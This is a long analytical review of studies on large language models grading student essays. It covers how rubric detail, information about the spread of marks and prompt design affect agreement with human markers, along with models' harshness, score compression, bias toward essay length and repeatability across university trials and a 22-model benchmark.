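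Each model marked every collection with two prompts. The "guidelines" prompt contained the full rubric. The "keywords" prompt for ELLIPSE and DREsS gave only a role, the names of the criteria and a scale from poor to excellent. The ASAP 2.0 version did not name any criteria, so grading with it was unconstrained.

| Model | ASAP 2.0, keywords → guidelines | ELLIPSE, keywords → guidelines | DREsS, keywords → guidelines |
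|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.533 → 0.601 | 0.321 → 0.235 | 0.414 → 0.394 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.496 → 0.592 | 0.201 → 0.214 | 0.371 → 0.342 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.373 → 0.463 | 0.184 → 0.173 | 0.267 → 0.216 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.117 → 0.299 | 0.070 → 0.100 | 0.091 → 0.074 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.137 → 0.261 | 0.078 → 0.078 | 0.123 → 0.100 |

(All figures are QWK.)

All five models did better with the full rubric on ASAP 2.0, by 0.07 to 0.18, and worse on DREsS, by 0.05 or less. Kucia and colleagues conclude that concise prompts generally work better when a model marks several criteria. On ELLIPSE, only Llama 3.1 70B clearly did better with a concise prompt. Of the other four models, two did slightly better with the full rubric, one did slightly worse and one did not change.

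They suggest that long descriptions of many criteria put competing demands on the model, while a single overall mark benefits from a fuller description. But the two kinds of collection also had different starting points. On ASAP 2.0 the models went from no criteria to a full rubric, while on ELLIPSE and DREsS they went from named criteria to described ones. The results could also be explained if most of the benefit came from naming the qualities to be judged, and long descriptions of each level added little. This would also fit the Tokyo result, where a 78-word rubric worked about as well as a 375-word one.

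The exact agreement of Llama 3.1 70B on ASAP 2.0 rose from 17.4% with the keywords prompt to 47.1% with the full rubric, which looks like a far bigger gain than the one in QWK. Part of the rise in exact agreement is probably due to the format of the marks. With the keywords prompt, the model's average error was 0.73 of a mark. If it had given only whole marks, it would have been at least one mark out on each of the 82.6% of essays it got wrong, and its average error would have been at least 0.83. Unless one of the figures is mistaken, the model gave some fractional marks, although the prompt asked for steps of 1. If these were half marks, nearly one essay in five must have received one.

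### Harshness or poor judgement?

Most of the models in this study marked too harshly, and the full rubric changed how harshly. The form of the QWK equation that uses means and variances makes it possible to estimate what would remain if someone removed the average bias by adding a constant to every mark. For Llama 3.1 70B, using the bias and standard deviations that Kucia and colleagues report:

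| What the model marked | Average bias, keywords → guidelines | QWK, keywords → guidelines | Estimated QWK without the bias, keywords → guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, overall | −0.39 → −0.05 | 0.533 → 0.601 | 0.59 → 0.60 |
| ELLIPSE, cohesion | −0.12 → −0.55 | 0.566 → 0.412 | 0.58 → 0.58 |
| ELLIPSE, syntax | −0.48 → −0.73 | 0.414 → 0.265 | 0.54 → 0.47 |
| ELLIPSE, grammar | −1.04 → −0.95 | 0.203 → 0.163 | 0.49 → 0.40 |

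These are approximations, because the published figures are averages over two parts of each collection and a real correction would have to keep scores within the scale. They suggest that on ASAP 2.0 the rubric improved the model's strictness much more than its ability to tell good essays from bad ones. On cohesion, the longer prompt did harm only by making the model stricter. On syntax and grammar, it seems to have also made the model worse at telling good essays from bad ones, since a gap remains after the correction.

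The model was harshest on grammar and conventions, where it scored essays about a full mark below the human raters on a five-point scale. Kucia and colleagues note that their prompts specified only an "expert essay grader" and left out the writers' age and language background, so the models may have defaulted to the standard of an ideal native speaker. Yoshida's role description identified the writers as second-language learners.

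Kucia and colleagues recommend measuring the bias on a small set of human-marked essays and subtracting it from the model's scores. To see how many essays this takes, they started with five and added five at a time until a bootstrap interval for the average bias no longer included zero. On ELLIPSE, the median was five essays. For Llama 3.1 70B on ASAP 2.0, the keywords prompt needed 20 essays. The guidelines prompt, whose bias was nearly zero, needed 515 in one part of the collection and 1,460 in the other.

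Five essays are enough to detect that a model marks grammar harshly, but too few to measure how harshly. The grammar figures imply that the model's error has a standard deviation of about 0.6 across essays. With five essays, the estimated bias could easily be half a mark too high or too low, and a school that corrected every mark by that estimate would add a new error.

### Rewording a rubric without changing its meaning

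Changing a rubric's tone can also shift a model's marks. In *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs*, Pol and Xie (2025) used ten expert-marked history essays that the College Board had published with their rubrics. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked each essay with the original rubric, a version in affirming language and a version that emphasized deficits. To check that the versions kept the same meaning, they measured the similarity between them with SBERT, a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers and compares them, and required a score of at least 0.95 out of 1.

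The original wording gave the highest exact agreement, about 74%. The affirming version raised the average mark by 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 6, and the negative version lowered it by 1.2 compared with the human marks. The negative version affected Gemini's marks much more than GPT-4o's. Among essays that experts had marked 3 or 4, Gemini lowered marks about four times as often (299% more).

With only ten essays, a figure like 299% could rest on a handful of marks. The similarity check can also miss a change in meaning. "Earns the point if the thesis is defensible" and "loses the point unless the thesis is fully defensible" share most of their words, so a program may rate them as similar, but "fully" sets a stricter standard. Some of the drop of 1.2 marks may therefore come from the stricter standard. The result is still a useful warning for a teacher who rewrites a rubric in a sterner tone,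 since a drop of that size could lower a student's result by a whole grade.

### Twenty-seven prompts and three models of 2026

The experiments described so far changed one part of the prompt. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, 2026), a poster at the Educational Data Mining conference, varied three parts at once and used newer models. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 153 undergraduate psychology essays from three British universities on the percentage scale.

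The prompts varied in three ways. They included no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric for the assignment. They also included no information about the usual spread of marks, a statement of that spread (such as the share of essays that receive a First), or that statement with a warning that language models tend to squeeze marks towards the middle. Finally, they asked the model to give a mark directly, to judge three qualities before combining them, or to pick a grade band and weigh the evidence for and against it. Combining these options gave 27 prompts for each model.

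Corsi and colleagues measured error by the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between the model's mark and the human one. They then used analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variance in RMSE between prompts came from each part of the prompt. The criteria accounted for 57% of the variance for Gemini but had no significant effect for GPT or Claude. The way the model had to reach its mark accounted for 35% for GPT and 32% for Claude, and information about the spread of marks accounted for another 24% for Claude.

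The 57% is a share of the differences between Gemini's prompts, not a share of a student's mark. When Corsi and colleagues analysed Gemini's individual marks, the effect of the criteria was about 1.5%, because the essays differ much more than the prompts do. The 57% is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 29% to 78%, because there were only 27 prompts per model.

Nor was more detail always better, as the best and worst combinations at each university show:

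| University | Lowest error | Highest error | Error from giving every essay the average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gemini, full rubric: 5.84 | Claude, no rubric: 10.94 | 6.95 |
| B | GPT, full rubric: 9.74 | Gemini, full rubric: 13.89 | 11.44 |
| C | Gemini, no rubric: 6.40 | Claude, no rubric: 10.19 | 7.02 |

The best result at university C came from a prompt with the spread of marks and the warning but no rubric, while the worst at university B came from a prompt with the full rubric. The gaps in the table are somewhat exaggerated because Corsi and colleagues picked the best and worst results on the same essays they used to measure them, about 50 per university. Still, the worst combinations, including one with a full rubric, did worse than a program that gave every essay the average mark.

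### Did criteria double GPT-4's accuracy?

*Harnessing LLMs for multi-dimensional writing assessment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested the older models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 and reported a much larger effect, with increases of 112% and 114% in scoring accuracy. *Prompt Design for LLM Essay Scoring* (2026), an article in a journal for high-school researchers, cites this as proof that criteria in the prompt more than doubled GPT-4's accuracy compared with a basic prompt.

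The original does not support that claim. Tang and colleagues obtained the increases with a prompt that combined criteria, sample essays and a request for justification, so they can't be attributed to the criteria alone. The baseline is also ambiguous. The abstract says GPT-4 improved markedly "over GPT-3.5 and Claude 2" and then gives the two percentages, which could well be GPT-4's lead over each of those models rather than its gain from a better prompt. Even with careful prompting, GPT-4's agreement was moderate, with a QWK of 0.551 for ideas and 0.584 for organisation. The study is now mainly of interest as a record of what the models of 2023 could do.

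The 2026 article found that a rubric can reduce accuracy. It used 5,099 segments from 500 American school essays, each labelled Ineffective, Adequate or Effective by human raters. Adding the full definitions of these labels to the prompt cut the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, from 37.6% to 29.8% and made its ratings more generous. Telling the models that most segments are Adequate and to prefer that label when in doubt raised the accuracy of both DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Both were still less accurate than always answering "Adequate", which would score 79%, but they did better on measures that weight the three labels equally. Two trained human raters agreed on only 71.8% of the segments, so the labels are uncertain.

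The definitions describe an effective claim but not how rare one is, and human raters seldom used the top label. This may also be why information about the spread of marks helped Claude in Corsi and colleagues' experiment.

### Sixty-five studies and a QWK from −0.10 to 0.97

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the broadest review of the question in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*. They searched six databases for work from January 2022 to August 2025, screened 248 abstracts and kept 65 studies that compared a generative model's essay marks with human ones. GPT-4 appeared in 32 of the studies, GPT-3.5 in 22, Claude in five and Gemini in three, so the synthesis mostly covers OpenAI's models of 2023 and 2024.

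QWK in these studies ranges from −0.10, slightly worse than chance, to 0.97. Li and colleagues did not calculate an average, because some studies report only their best result while others report dozens, and many use correlations instead of QWK. In the first version of their paper, they described overall agreement as "moderate to good". In the revised version, they conclude that the evidence cannot show whether agreement is high enough to justify using these models to score essays.

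The synthesis does not show that rubric use explains the spread. Li and colleagues observed that agreement tended to be higher with detailed rubrics and example essays, with GPT-4 rather than GPT-3.5, and on standard collections such as ASAP and TOEFL11, but they write that "no firm conclusions can be drawn" about the effect of any of these.

Their classification of the studies would have made a test difficult because it had no category for a prompt without a rubric. They recorded 37 studies with analytic rubrics, 26 with holistic ones, one with both and one unknown. They cite two studies for the benefit of rubrics and examples, but one of these, by Masikisiki and colleagues in 2023, is evidence about examples. Both of its prompts described the scoring rubric, and the second also included essays with lower and higher marks. With those essays added, agreement rose from 0.14 to 0.53 for ChatGPT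 and from −0.10 to 0.32 for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

Results can vary as much within one study as between studies. In a 2024 paper, Lee and colleagues reported QWK from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompting method and the essays. A study like that looks much better if it publishes only its best figure, and Li and colleagues suspect that computer scientists report selectively in this way more often than language and education researchers do. Hardy combined results statistically for short answers, but there is no equivalent for essays yet. Li and colleagues propose that a future meta-analysis keep to collections such as ASAP and TOEFL11, where researchers can compare prompts and models on the same kinds of essays.

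## The Cambridge-led trial: current models marking 761 university essays

The 27-prompt experiment on psychology essays, where the best prompt differed between models and between universities, was the first stage of a larger trial called OpRaise. Psychologists and AI researchers at the University of Cambridge lead it, with colleagues at Manchester Metropolitan University, Nottingham and elsewhere. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* gave the main results in May 2026. In October, *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) gave the prompts, the error under each one and a fuller analysis.

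The trial used 761 pieces of assessed work that 125 students submitted between 2022 and 2025. Most are essays from exams or coursework, and the rest include research reports and case studies. Cambridge students supplied 133 of the pieces, Nottingham students 172 and Manchester Metropolitan students 456. Each piece has one official mark on the British percentage scale, which corresponds to a degree class: a First from 70, an upper second (2:1) from 60, a lower second (2:2) from 50, a Third from 40 and a Fail below that. Markers may give only certain marks, such as 62, 65 and 68 for a 2:1.

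GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked the essays in March 2026. The researchers used Flash, one of Google's smaller models, because access limits ruled out the larger ones. The models received each essay in a separate request, with no example essays. Corsi and colleagues picked the best prompt for each model on 153 essays and measured its accuracy on the other 608, so the choice of prompt could not inflate the final results.

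### From two sentences to the full rubric

The shortest prompt, used for unconstrained grading, has two sentences and an instruction about the output format. It tells the model that it is an experienced examiner marking undergraduate psychology at the named university, and asks for a mark on the university's 0–100 scale. The longer prompts add blocks of fixed text on the criteria, the usual spread of marks or how to reach a mark.

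The criteria came from each university's published rubric. The summary of grade boundaries for Cambridge, for example, described a First as showing "excellent range and command of material, original critical analysis" and named seven criteria.

The spread of marks given in each prompt came from that university's share of the 153 pieces. The Nottingham prompt stated that about 9% of a sample of earlier submissions had received Firsts, 50% 2:1s, 38% 2:2s and 3% Thirds. The version with a warning about score compression also told the model to use the full scale where the evidence justified it.

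With some prompts, the model had to judge each criterion or choose a degree class before giving a mark. OpRaise describes this as asking the models to justify aspects of their evaluation. But the prompts included instructions to do this reasoning internally and leave it out of the answer, so nobody could check whether the models did it.

The table shows the effect of each addition by itself. The figures are root mean squared errors in marks on the 153 pieces, so lower is better.

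| Added to the two-sentence prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.68 | 9.84 | 9.34 |
| Summary of grade boundaries | 11.24 | 9.81 | 9.19 |
| Full rubric | 10.93 | 11.86 | 9.20 |
| Usual spread of marks | 10.55 | 8.72 | 9.35 |
| Spread of marks and warning | 10.85 | 9.05 | 9.38 |
| Judge each criterion first | 11.42 | 9.87 | 9.20 |
| Choose a degree class first | 11.06 | 10.35 | 9.34 |
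| Full rubric, spread, warning, class first | 10.46 | 11.40 | 9.16 |
| Best of all 27 prompts | 10.45 | 8.58 | 8.76 |

Giving every essay its university's average mark would produce an error of about 9.9 marks across the three universities, based on figures in the earlier poster by Corsi and colleagues. Claude's error was larger than this with all 27 prompts, partly because its marks were about four points too low on average. GPT's error was smaller with all 27, but never by much more than a mark.

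Adding the usual spread of marks to the prompt helped most. Averaged over all the prompts, it cut the typical gap between the model's mark and the human one by about half a mark for Claude and Gemini. It did not improve GPT's accuracy, and it lowered GPT's marks by 0.9 when they were already too harsh. The warning about middling marks improved no model and made Claude slightly worse. The full rubric made no real difference to Claude or GPT, and it widened Gemini's typical gap by 1.26 marks.

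The full rubric seemed to help Claude when it was the only addition to the prompt, but the gain disappeared once the prompt also gave the spread of marks. Perhaps both additions helped mainly by showing Claude where marks should fall. The pattern did not pass the trial's strictest statistical test, so it may be noise.

None of the three winning prompts included the full rubric. Claude's gave the spread of marks and told the model to choose a class first. Gemini's gave the spread and told the model to judge each criterion, while GPT's added the summary of boundaries and the warning to that. Corsi and colleagues label the Claude and Gemini prompts "no rubric", but this is slightly misleading for Gemini, whose prompt lists the university's criteria by name. Compared with the two-sentence prompt, the winners reduced the error by 1.2 marks for Claude, 1.3 for Gemini and 0.6 for GPT. These modest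 gains are probably overestimates, since each is the best of 27 results on the same essays.

This differs from what Kucia and colleagues found on American school essays, where a full rubric helped every model that had to give one overall mark. Their short prompt did not indicate the standard expected, whereas the OpRaise prompt names a British university, a subject and a familiar scale. A model may already have learned roughly what a 2:1 in psychology looks like. Gemini's result resembles Yoshida's finding that Gemini 1.5 Flash marked less accurately as the rubric grew longer, but two small Google models are not enough to show that the whole family has this weakness.

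A school can't assume the winning prompts will work best on its own essays. The 153 pieces included only 27 from Cambridge and 34 from Nottingham, not about 50 from each university as the poster had stated, so which prompt did best at any one university was partly luck. The ranking of the 27 prompts at one university did not reliably predict their ranking at another, with rank correlations between −0.61 and 0.53.

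### Matching the degree class

OpRaise's headline figures are averages across the three models, with more weight given to the more accurate ones. The table shows the results for the 608 essays that were not used to choose the prompts.

| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of work | 106 | 138 | 364 |
| Same degree class as the human mark | 63% | 53% | 35% |
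| Share that humans marked as a 2:1 | 53% | about 50% | 36% |
| Average gap between model and human mark | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| QWK | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Standard deviation of human marks | 9.0 | 7.0 | 11.2 |

(Nottingham's share of 2:1s comes from its 34 pieces in the smaller set.)

A program that gave every essay a 2:1 would have matched the human class on 53% of the Cambridge work, about 50% of the Nottingham work and 36% of the Manchester Metropolitan work. The models beat it by ten percentage points at Cambridge, by a few at Nottingham and not at all at Manchester Metropolitan. Unlike such a program, the models also ranked the essays in an order that resembled the human one. The rank correlation at Cambridge was 0.68, inside the range of 0.47 to 0.93 that Corsi and colleagues cite for pairs of human markers on a psychology degree. It was 0.48 at Nottingham and 0.39 at Manchester Metropolitan.

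A narrow range of grades makes it easier for a model to match the class, because a class is ten marks wide. If every human mark were 65, a model could be off by four marks in either direction and still give the right class. If the marks ran from 45 to 85, errors of that size would cross a boundary much more often, and a model that tends to give marks around 60 would also make larger errors. However, a narrow range lowers QWK, which measures errors relative to the spread of the marks. The average gap was the same at Cambridge and Nottingham, but Nottingham's marks varied less and its QWK was much lower.

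Corsi and colleagues calculated that the mix of grades explained about 12% of the difference in the models' average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan, or 0.4 of 3.1 marks. Even on work that humans had marked in the 60s, the models were out by 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. Their analysis only partly supports the University of Cambridge announcement, which suggests that the range of grades explains the differences between universities and that Cambridge's was the narrowest. Nottingham had the narrowest range, although more than half of Cambridge's marks fell in the 2:1 class.

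The 12% refers to the size of the errors, and the mix of grades probably matters more for how often the models match the official class. The program that always answers "2:1" would do 17 points better at Cambridge than at Manchester Metropolitan, while the models did 28 points better there. The remaining 11 points could come from the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking. The data can't separate these because each piece has only one official mark.

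### Strong essays too low, weak essays too high

OpRaise reports that every model gave an essay a human had marked 75 several points less, and one marked 50 several points more. The later figures show larger errors towards both ends of the mark range. Work that humans gave a First received 11.9 marks too few on average, and work they marked below 50 received 11.6 too many. Work in the low 60s received only 1.7 too few.

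When two essays' human marks differed by ten, a model's marks for them differed by only 2.5 to 3. Based on the trend across all 608 pieces, an essay with a human mark of 75 gets about 64 from a model, which moves it from a First to a 2:1. An essay with a human mark of 50 gets about 57.

Some of this would happen with any second reader, because some very high marks are partly good luck with the marker. If two human markers correlate at 0.6 and spread their marks equally, an essay that one puts ten marks above average will be put about six above by the other. The models put such essays less than three marks above average, so chance alone doesn't explain the result. Neither the warning in the prompt nor averaging the models' marks removed it.

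### Repeatable marks can still be wrong

Corsi and colleagues had the models mark 165 pieces five times each. Gemini gave the same degree class every time for 99.4% of them, Claude for 98.2% and GPT for 86.7%. The marks were this stable partly because the researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, to zero.

Repeatability means that an essay gets the same mark each time, and validity means that the mark reflects the quality the examiner meant to judge. A program that gave every essay 61 would be perfectly repeatable but would measure nothing. Repeated marking exposes random error, which averaging can reduce, but not consistent error, such as undervaluing a brilliant essay by 12 marks every time.

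The models' own confidence ratings did not help to find the errors either, because each model gave almost the same rating to every essay and higher confidence did not go with smaller errors. The ratings averaged 60 out of 100 for Claude, 77 for GPT and 88 for Gemini.

A second model is a weak check on the first because the models tend to err in the same direction. OpRaise found a QWK above 0.74 for every pair of models, while each model's QWK with the human marks was between 0.37 and 0.39 across the three universities combined. All three models gave the same class on only 56% of the work, but they erred in the same direction on 63% of it, compared with 19% if their errors had been independent. They agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed with humans least.

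The analysis of language gives some reason to doubt that the models noticed something real that the single human marker missed. Corsi and colleagues reduced 33 measures, such as vocabulary range and sentence length, to six. Together with the university, these six explained 38.5% of the variance in the models' combined marks and 11.1% of the variance in the human marks. Essays with more complex sentences tended to get higher marks from every model, but sentence complexity had no detectable relation to the human marks. OpRaise also lists length among the things that models over-reward, but in the later analysis length predicted the human marks at least as strongly as the models' marks. The gap between 38.5% and 11.1% probably overstates the difference in judgement, because human marks contain more random error and so a smaller share of their variance is predictable.

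### Cardiff and Melbourne: ChatGPT with a rubric every time

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, compared GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, using them through the ChatGPT website much as a student or lecturer would. The study involved Cardiff University and the University of Melbourne. From 450 essays by first-year bioscience students, the researchers picked 50 of about 1,500 words that covered a wide range of marks. One academic had marked each essay on seven criteria, such as content, organisation and presentation, and a weighted combination gave the overall mark.

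All four prompting conditions included the rubric, so the study can't show what a rubric adds. In condition A, ChatGPT received the rubric and one essay at a time. In condition B, it marked the essays one after another in the same chat. Condition C added human marks, and condition D added human marks with written feedback.

The average human mark was 66.1. In condition A, GPT-4o's average was about the same and GPT-5.1's was 3.6 lower. Marking in a single chat (condition B), as a lecturer would by pasting a whole class's essays into one conversation, raised both models' averages by about seven marks and produced the narrowest spread. Kay and colleagues suspect that marks drift upward as the chat goes on, though they did not analyse the order of the essays. Giving the models human marks and feedback brought their averages closer to the human average, but still two to five marks above it, and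 the improvement was uneven.

Average marks hide most of the problem, which is that ChatGPT marks weak essays higher than humans do and strong essays lower. The researchers' statistical model predicts that ChatGPT gives about 16 marks more to an essay with a human mark of 50, and about 13 fewer to one with a human mark of 80. Both end up near 66, so ChatGPT barely separated essays that a human had placed 30 marks apart. The researchers deliberately chose very good and very weak essays, which makes this easier to see than it would be in an ordinary class.

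For single essays, the overall AI mark ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it. The gaps on individual criteria were wider, reaching 40 marks for organisation. Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026) reported the 40-mark gap, and Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) presented it as the gap between two grades for a whole essay, but it applies only to organisation. Errors on different criteria partly cancel in the overall mark, so a student who used the separate marks to decide what to improve could be badly misled even when the overall mark looked right.

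ChatGPT's marks were also less repeatable than those in the OpRaise trial. When each model marked 15 essays five times, the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated marks are identical, was 0.97 for GPT-4o's overall marks, 0.82 for GPT-5.1's overall marks, and 0.50 for GPT-5.1's marks on one criterion. The ChatGPT website probably leaves in some of the randomness that the OpRaise researchers switched off.

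OpRaise's models marked 1.5 to 3.6 points too low on average, while ChatGPT was too generous in most conditions, so a correction from one setting could make marks worse in the other. In both studies, marks were compressed at the top and bottom of the scale. Kay and colleagues suggest that rubrics which separate levels by words such as "good", "excellent" and "outstanding" give a model too little guidance, and that distinct descriptions of each level might help. They didn't test this, but such wording may also partly explain why university rubrics helped the OpRaise models so little.

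### The case for a second reader

OpRaise recommends that a human always decide the final mark, and describes two narrower uses for models. In quality assurance, a model marks alongside the human, and a large difference between their marks triggers a review. As a marking assistant, a model might sort the work by predicted quality or uncertainty, or expand a marker's short comments into fuller feedback. OpRaise would consider a model as the main marker only if performance improves.

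The best argument for using a model as a second reader is its repeatability, even though repeatability is weak evidence of validity. Human standards can drift between markers and from year to year, and Corsi and colleagues point out that a model that always gives the same essay the same mark provides a fixed reference for measuring that drift. The model's marks need not be right for this purpose, as long as their errors are consistent. A university would have to keep the same model version, because an update could change the reference without warning.

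Flagging individual essays is harder because the human mark alone explained 62% to 69% of the variation in the models' errors. A simple rule that flags large gaps between human and model marks would mostly pick out essays with very high or very low human marks, many of which will be sound. Busy markers might also defer to the model when its mark differs from theirs, which OpRaise lists as a question for further research.

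The staff and students in OpRaise's focus groups raised objections to AI marking that better accuracy would not resolve. There were only 25 participants, but they valued having essays read by someone who knows the course, and some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. Kay and colleagues advise against students even informally asking a model to predict their grade.

OpRaise also tells universities to test any system on their own assessments before using it. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* that the validity of AI marking in physics depends heavily on whether the task is a structured question, an essay or a plot, which is a further reason to test locally. If the model is the second reader, a local test would need to show how large a gap between its mark and the human's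 is normal at each human mark, so that a First is sent for review only when the model's mark is unusually low for a First.

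## Twenty-two models given the same rubric and the same output format

The university trials varied the prompt and tested only a few models. In November 2026, Rangel and Davalos instead gave 22 models the same prompt, with the official ASAP 2.0 rubric, the scale from 1 to 6 and one JSON output schema. Missing criteria, an unstated scale or model output with no clear mark therefore can't explain most of the errors that remain.

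Eighteen of the models are open-weight. They come from nine families and have between 21 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. Schools have a practical interest in these models because they can run them themselves, and data rules often prevent schools from sending student writing to an outside company. The 18 models marked the same random sample of 1,000 essays. The other four, proprietary models from Anthropic, marked only the first 50.

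### Size, price and release date

QWK ranged from 0.268 for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's open-weight models, to 0.604 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The median was 0.481. No open-weight model reached the usual threshold of 0.70 or the QWK of 0.745 between two human raters on this collection. The table compares eight of the 18 open-weight models with a program that gives every essay a 3.

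| Model | Parameters (billions) | QWK | Exact agreement | Two or more marks out | Average bias | Cost per 1,000 essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 744 | 0.604 | 48% | 6% | +0.10 | $1.83 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 0.578 | 49% | 5% | −0.09 | $0.29 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 | 0.499 | 45% | 6% | +0.11 | $1.74 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 1,040 | 0.493 | 45% | 7% | −0.01 | $7.20 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 550 | 0.490 | 37% | 14% | −0.43 | $1.67 |
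| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 0.472 | 41% | 9% | +0.28 | $2.38 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | 0.317 | 40% | 14% | −0.38 | $0.15 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 | 0.268 | 36% | 18% | −0.49 | $0.12 |
| Every essay marked 3 | | 0 | 37% | 15% | +0.06 | |

Nemotron-3-Ultra matched the human mark no more often than the program that ignores the text, and gpt-oss-20b missed it by two or more marks more often than that program did. Both still have a QWK well above zero because their marks tend to be higher when the human marks are higher.

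The figures for OpenAI's two models were low with two different prompts. Rangel and Davalos got 0.317 and 0.268, and Kucia and colleagues, who also used a full rubric but wrote their own prompt, got 0.299 and 0.261.

Larger models did not reliably agree better with human raters. The rank correlation between size and QWK was 0.37, which is not statistically significant, although a test on 18 models could easily miss a moderate relationship. Google's Gemma-4-31B has one twenty-fourth of GLM-5.2's parameters and costs about a sixth as much to run. The bootstrap interval for the difference in their QWK runs from −0.007 to 0.061, so they may be equally good. Size helped among the smallest models. QWK rose from 0.28 to 0.44 to 0.49 across the three sizes of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3, but both sizes of DeepSeek-V4 scored 0.47. Newer releases were sometimes worse than the ones before them, as GLM-5.3 was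 compared with GLM-5.2.

Price was an equally poor guide for the 11 models with measured costs. The most expensive, Kimi-K2.6, cost 62 times as much as the cheapest, gpt-oss-20b. Most of the difference comes from its list price per token, which is more than 20 times as high. It also produced about three times as many tokens per essay (1,862 against 580), including any reasoning before the mark. Gemma-4-31B produced only 62 tokens per essay. But Kimi-K2.6 would still mark 150 essays for about a dollar, so a teacher has little to gain from choosing a model on price.

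### Claude Fable 5.1 and a sample of 50

With the same prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 reached a QWK of 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734. Both models came close to the agreement between two human raters without fine-tuning, example essays or calibration. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.613, almost the same as the best open-weight model on these essays (0.610), and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.511.

These figures come from only 50 essays. The interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.588, slightly below the best open-weight result, to 0.853, far above human agreement. The open-weight models marked both the 50 essays and the full 1,000, and their scores show how much a sample this small can mislead. GLM-5.3 scored 0.378 on the 50 and 0.499 on the 1,000, while MiniMax-M2.7 scored 0.610 and 0.502. If the 50 essays have the same mix of marks as the full sample, only three or four have a human mark of 5 or 6,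 and QWK penalises large errors on those essays heavily.

Fable 5.1's interval overlaps those of the best open-weight models, and Rangel and Davalos rightly call the ranking unreliable. But overlapping intervals do not show that the models are equally good. All the models marked the same 50 essays, so a paired comparison like the one between Gemma-4-31B and GLM-5.2 would be a better test. If Fable 5.1's result holds up on a larger sample, a strong enough model given only the rubric can agree with human raters about as well as they agree with each other. The detailed error analysis covers only the open-weight models, so how far Fable 5.1 compresses its marks is unknown.

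### Too many 2s, 3s and 4s

Of the open-weight models' marks, 97% were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human marks. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that human raters had marked 6, and 2.15 to essays that human raters had marked 1. The median model gave a 5 or 6 to about two of the 72 essays that human raters had marked 5 or 6.

Kimi-K2.6 compresses its marks like the others, even though its average bias is almost exactly zero. On average, 12 of the 18 models are too harsh, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the most generous, so whether a language model marks harshly or leniently depends on the model.

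Averaging several models does not fix the compression because the models all err in the same direction. The median mark of the three best models gave a QWK of 0.594, and the median of 17 models gave 0.535, both lower than GLM-5.2 alone.

The typical model's marks were spread 0.62 times as widely as the human marks. The three models in the Cambridge-led trial look similar on this measure, with ratios that OpRaise puts between 0.47 and 0.82, although the trial used very different prompts and essays.

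It is possible to estimate how much of the disagreement comes from this squeeze. If two sets of marks have the same average, then

QWK = 2rk / (1 + k²)

where r is the correlation between them and k is the ratio of their spreads. The median correlation between model and human marks was 0.53. With k = 0.62, the formula gives a QWK of 0.47, close to the median of 0.48 that Rangel and Davalos observed. Restoring the full spread without changing the order of the essays makes k equal to 1, and QWK then equals the correlation, 0.53. For a typical open-weight model, then, compression seems to cost only about 0.05. (This is an approximation, because it uses a rank correlation and combines medians from different models.)

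Most of the gap between 0.48 and 0.745 remains after this correction, so the typical model also ranks the essays differently from the human raters. Rangel and Davalos conclude that calibration, not model capacity, limits zero-shot marking. The estimate suggests that this is only partly right. Compression still matters a great deal to the strongest writers, who lose one or two marks, and the weakest, who gain one or two, but there are too few of them to affect QWK much.

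### Essay length

Much of the difference between the models' ranking of the essays and the human ranking has to do with length. The rank correlation between word count and human mark is 0.73. The median correlation for the models' marks is 0.42, and no model exceeds 0.51. On the shortest fifth of the essays (up to 234 words), the median model marked 0.52 above the human mark. On the longest fifth (at least 478 words), it marked 0.78 below.

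Compression alone would produce some of this pattern, since short essays tend to be weak and long ones strong. But essay length still correlates with the human marks at 0.64 after controlling for the median model's mark. It would add nothing beyond the model's mark if the models ordered the essays as human raters do and only compressed the scale.

The most serious errors fit the same pattern. For 36 essays, at least two thirds of the models were two or more marks away from the human raters. The models marked 24 of these essays too low, and their median length was 674 words, about twice the usual length. The 12 marked too high had a median of 236 words. Agreement was also highest on the essay questions where human marks depended least on length. On "Car-free cities", length correlated with the human marks at 0.60 and with the models' marks at 0.52, and the median QWK was 0.58. On "Driverless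 cars", the correlations were 0.77 and 0.37, and the median QWK was 0.38.

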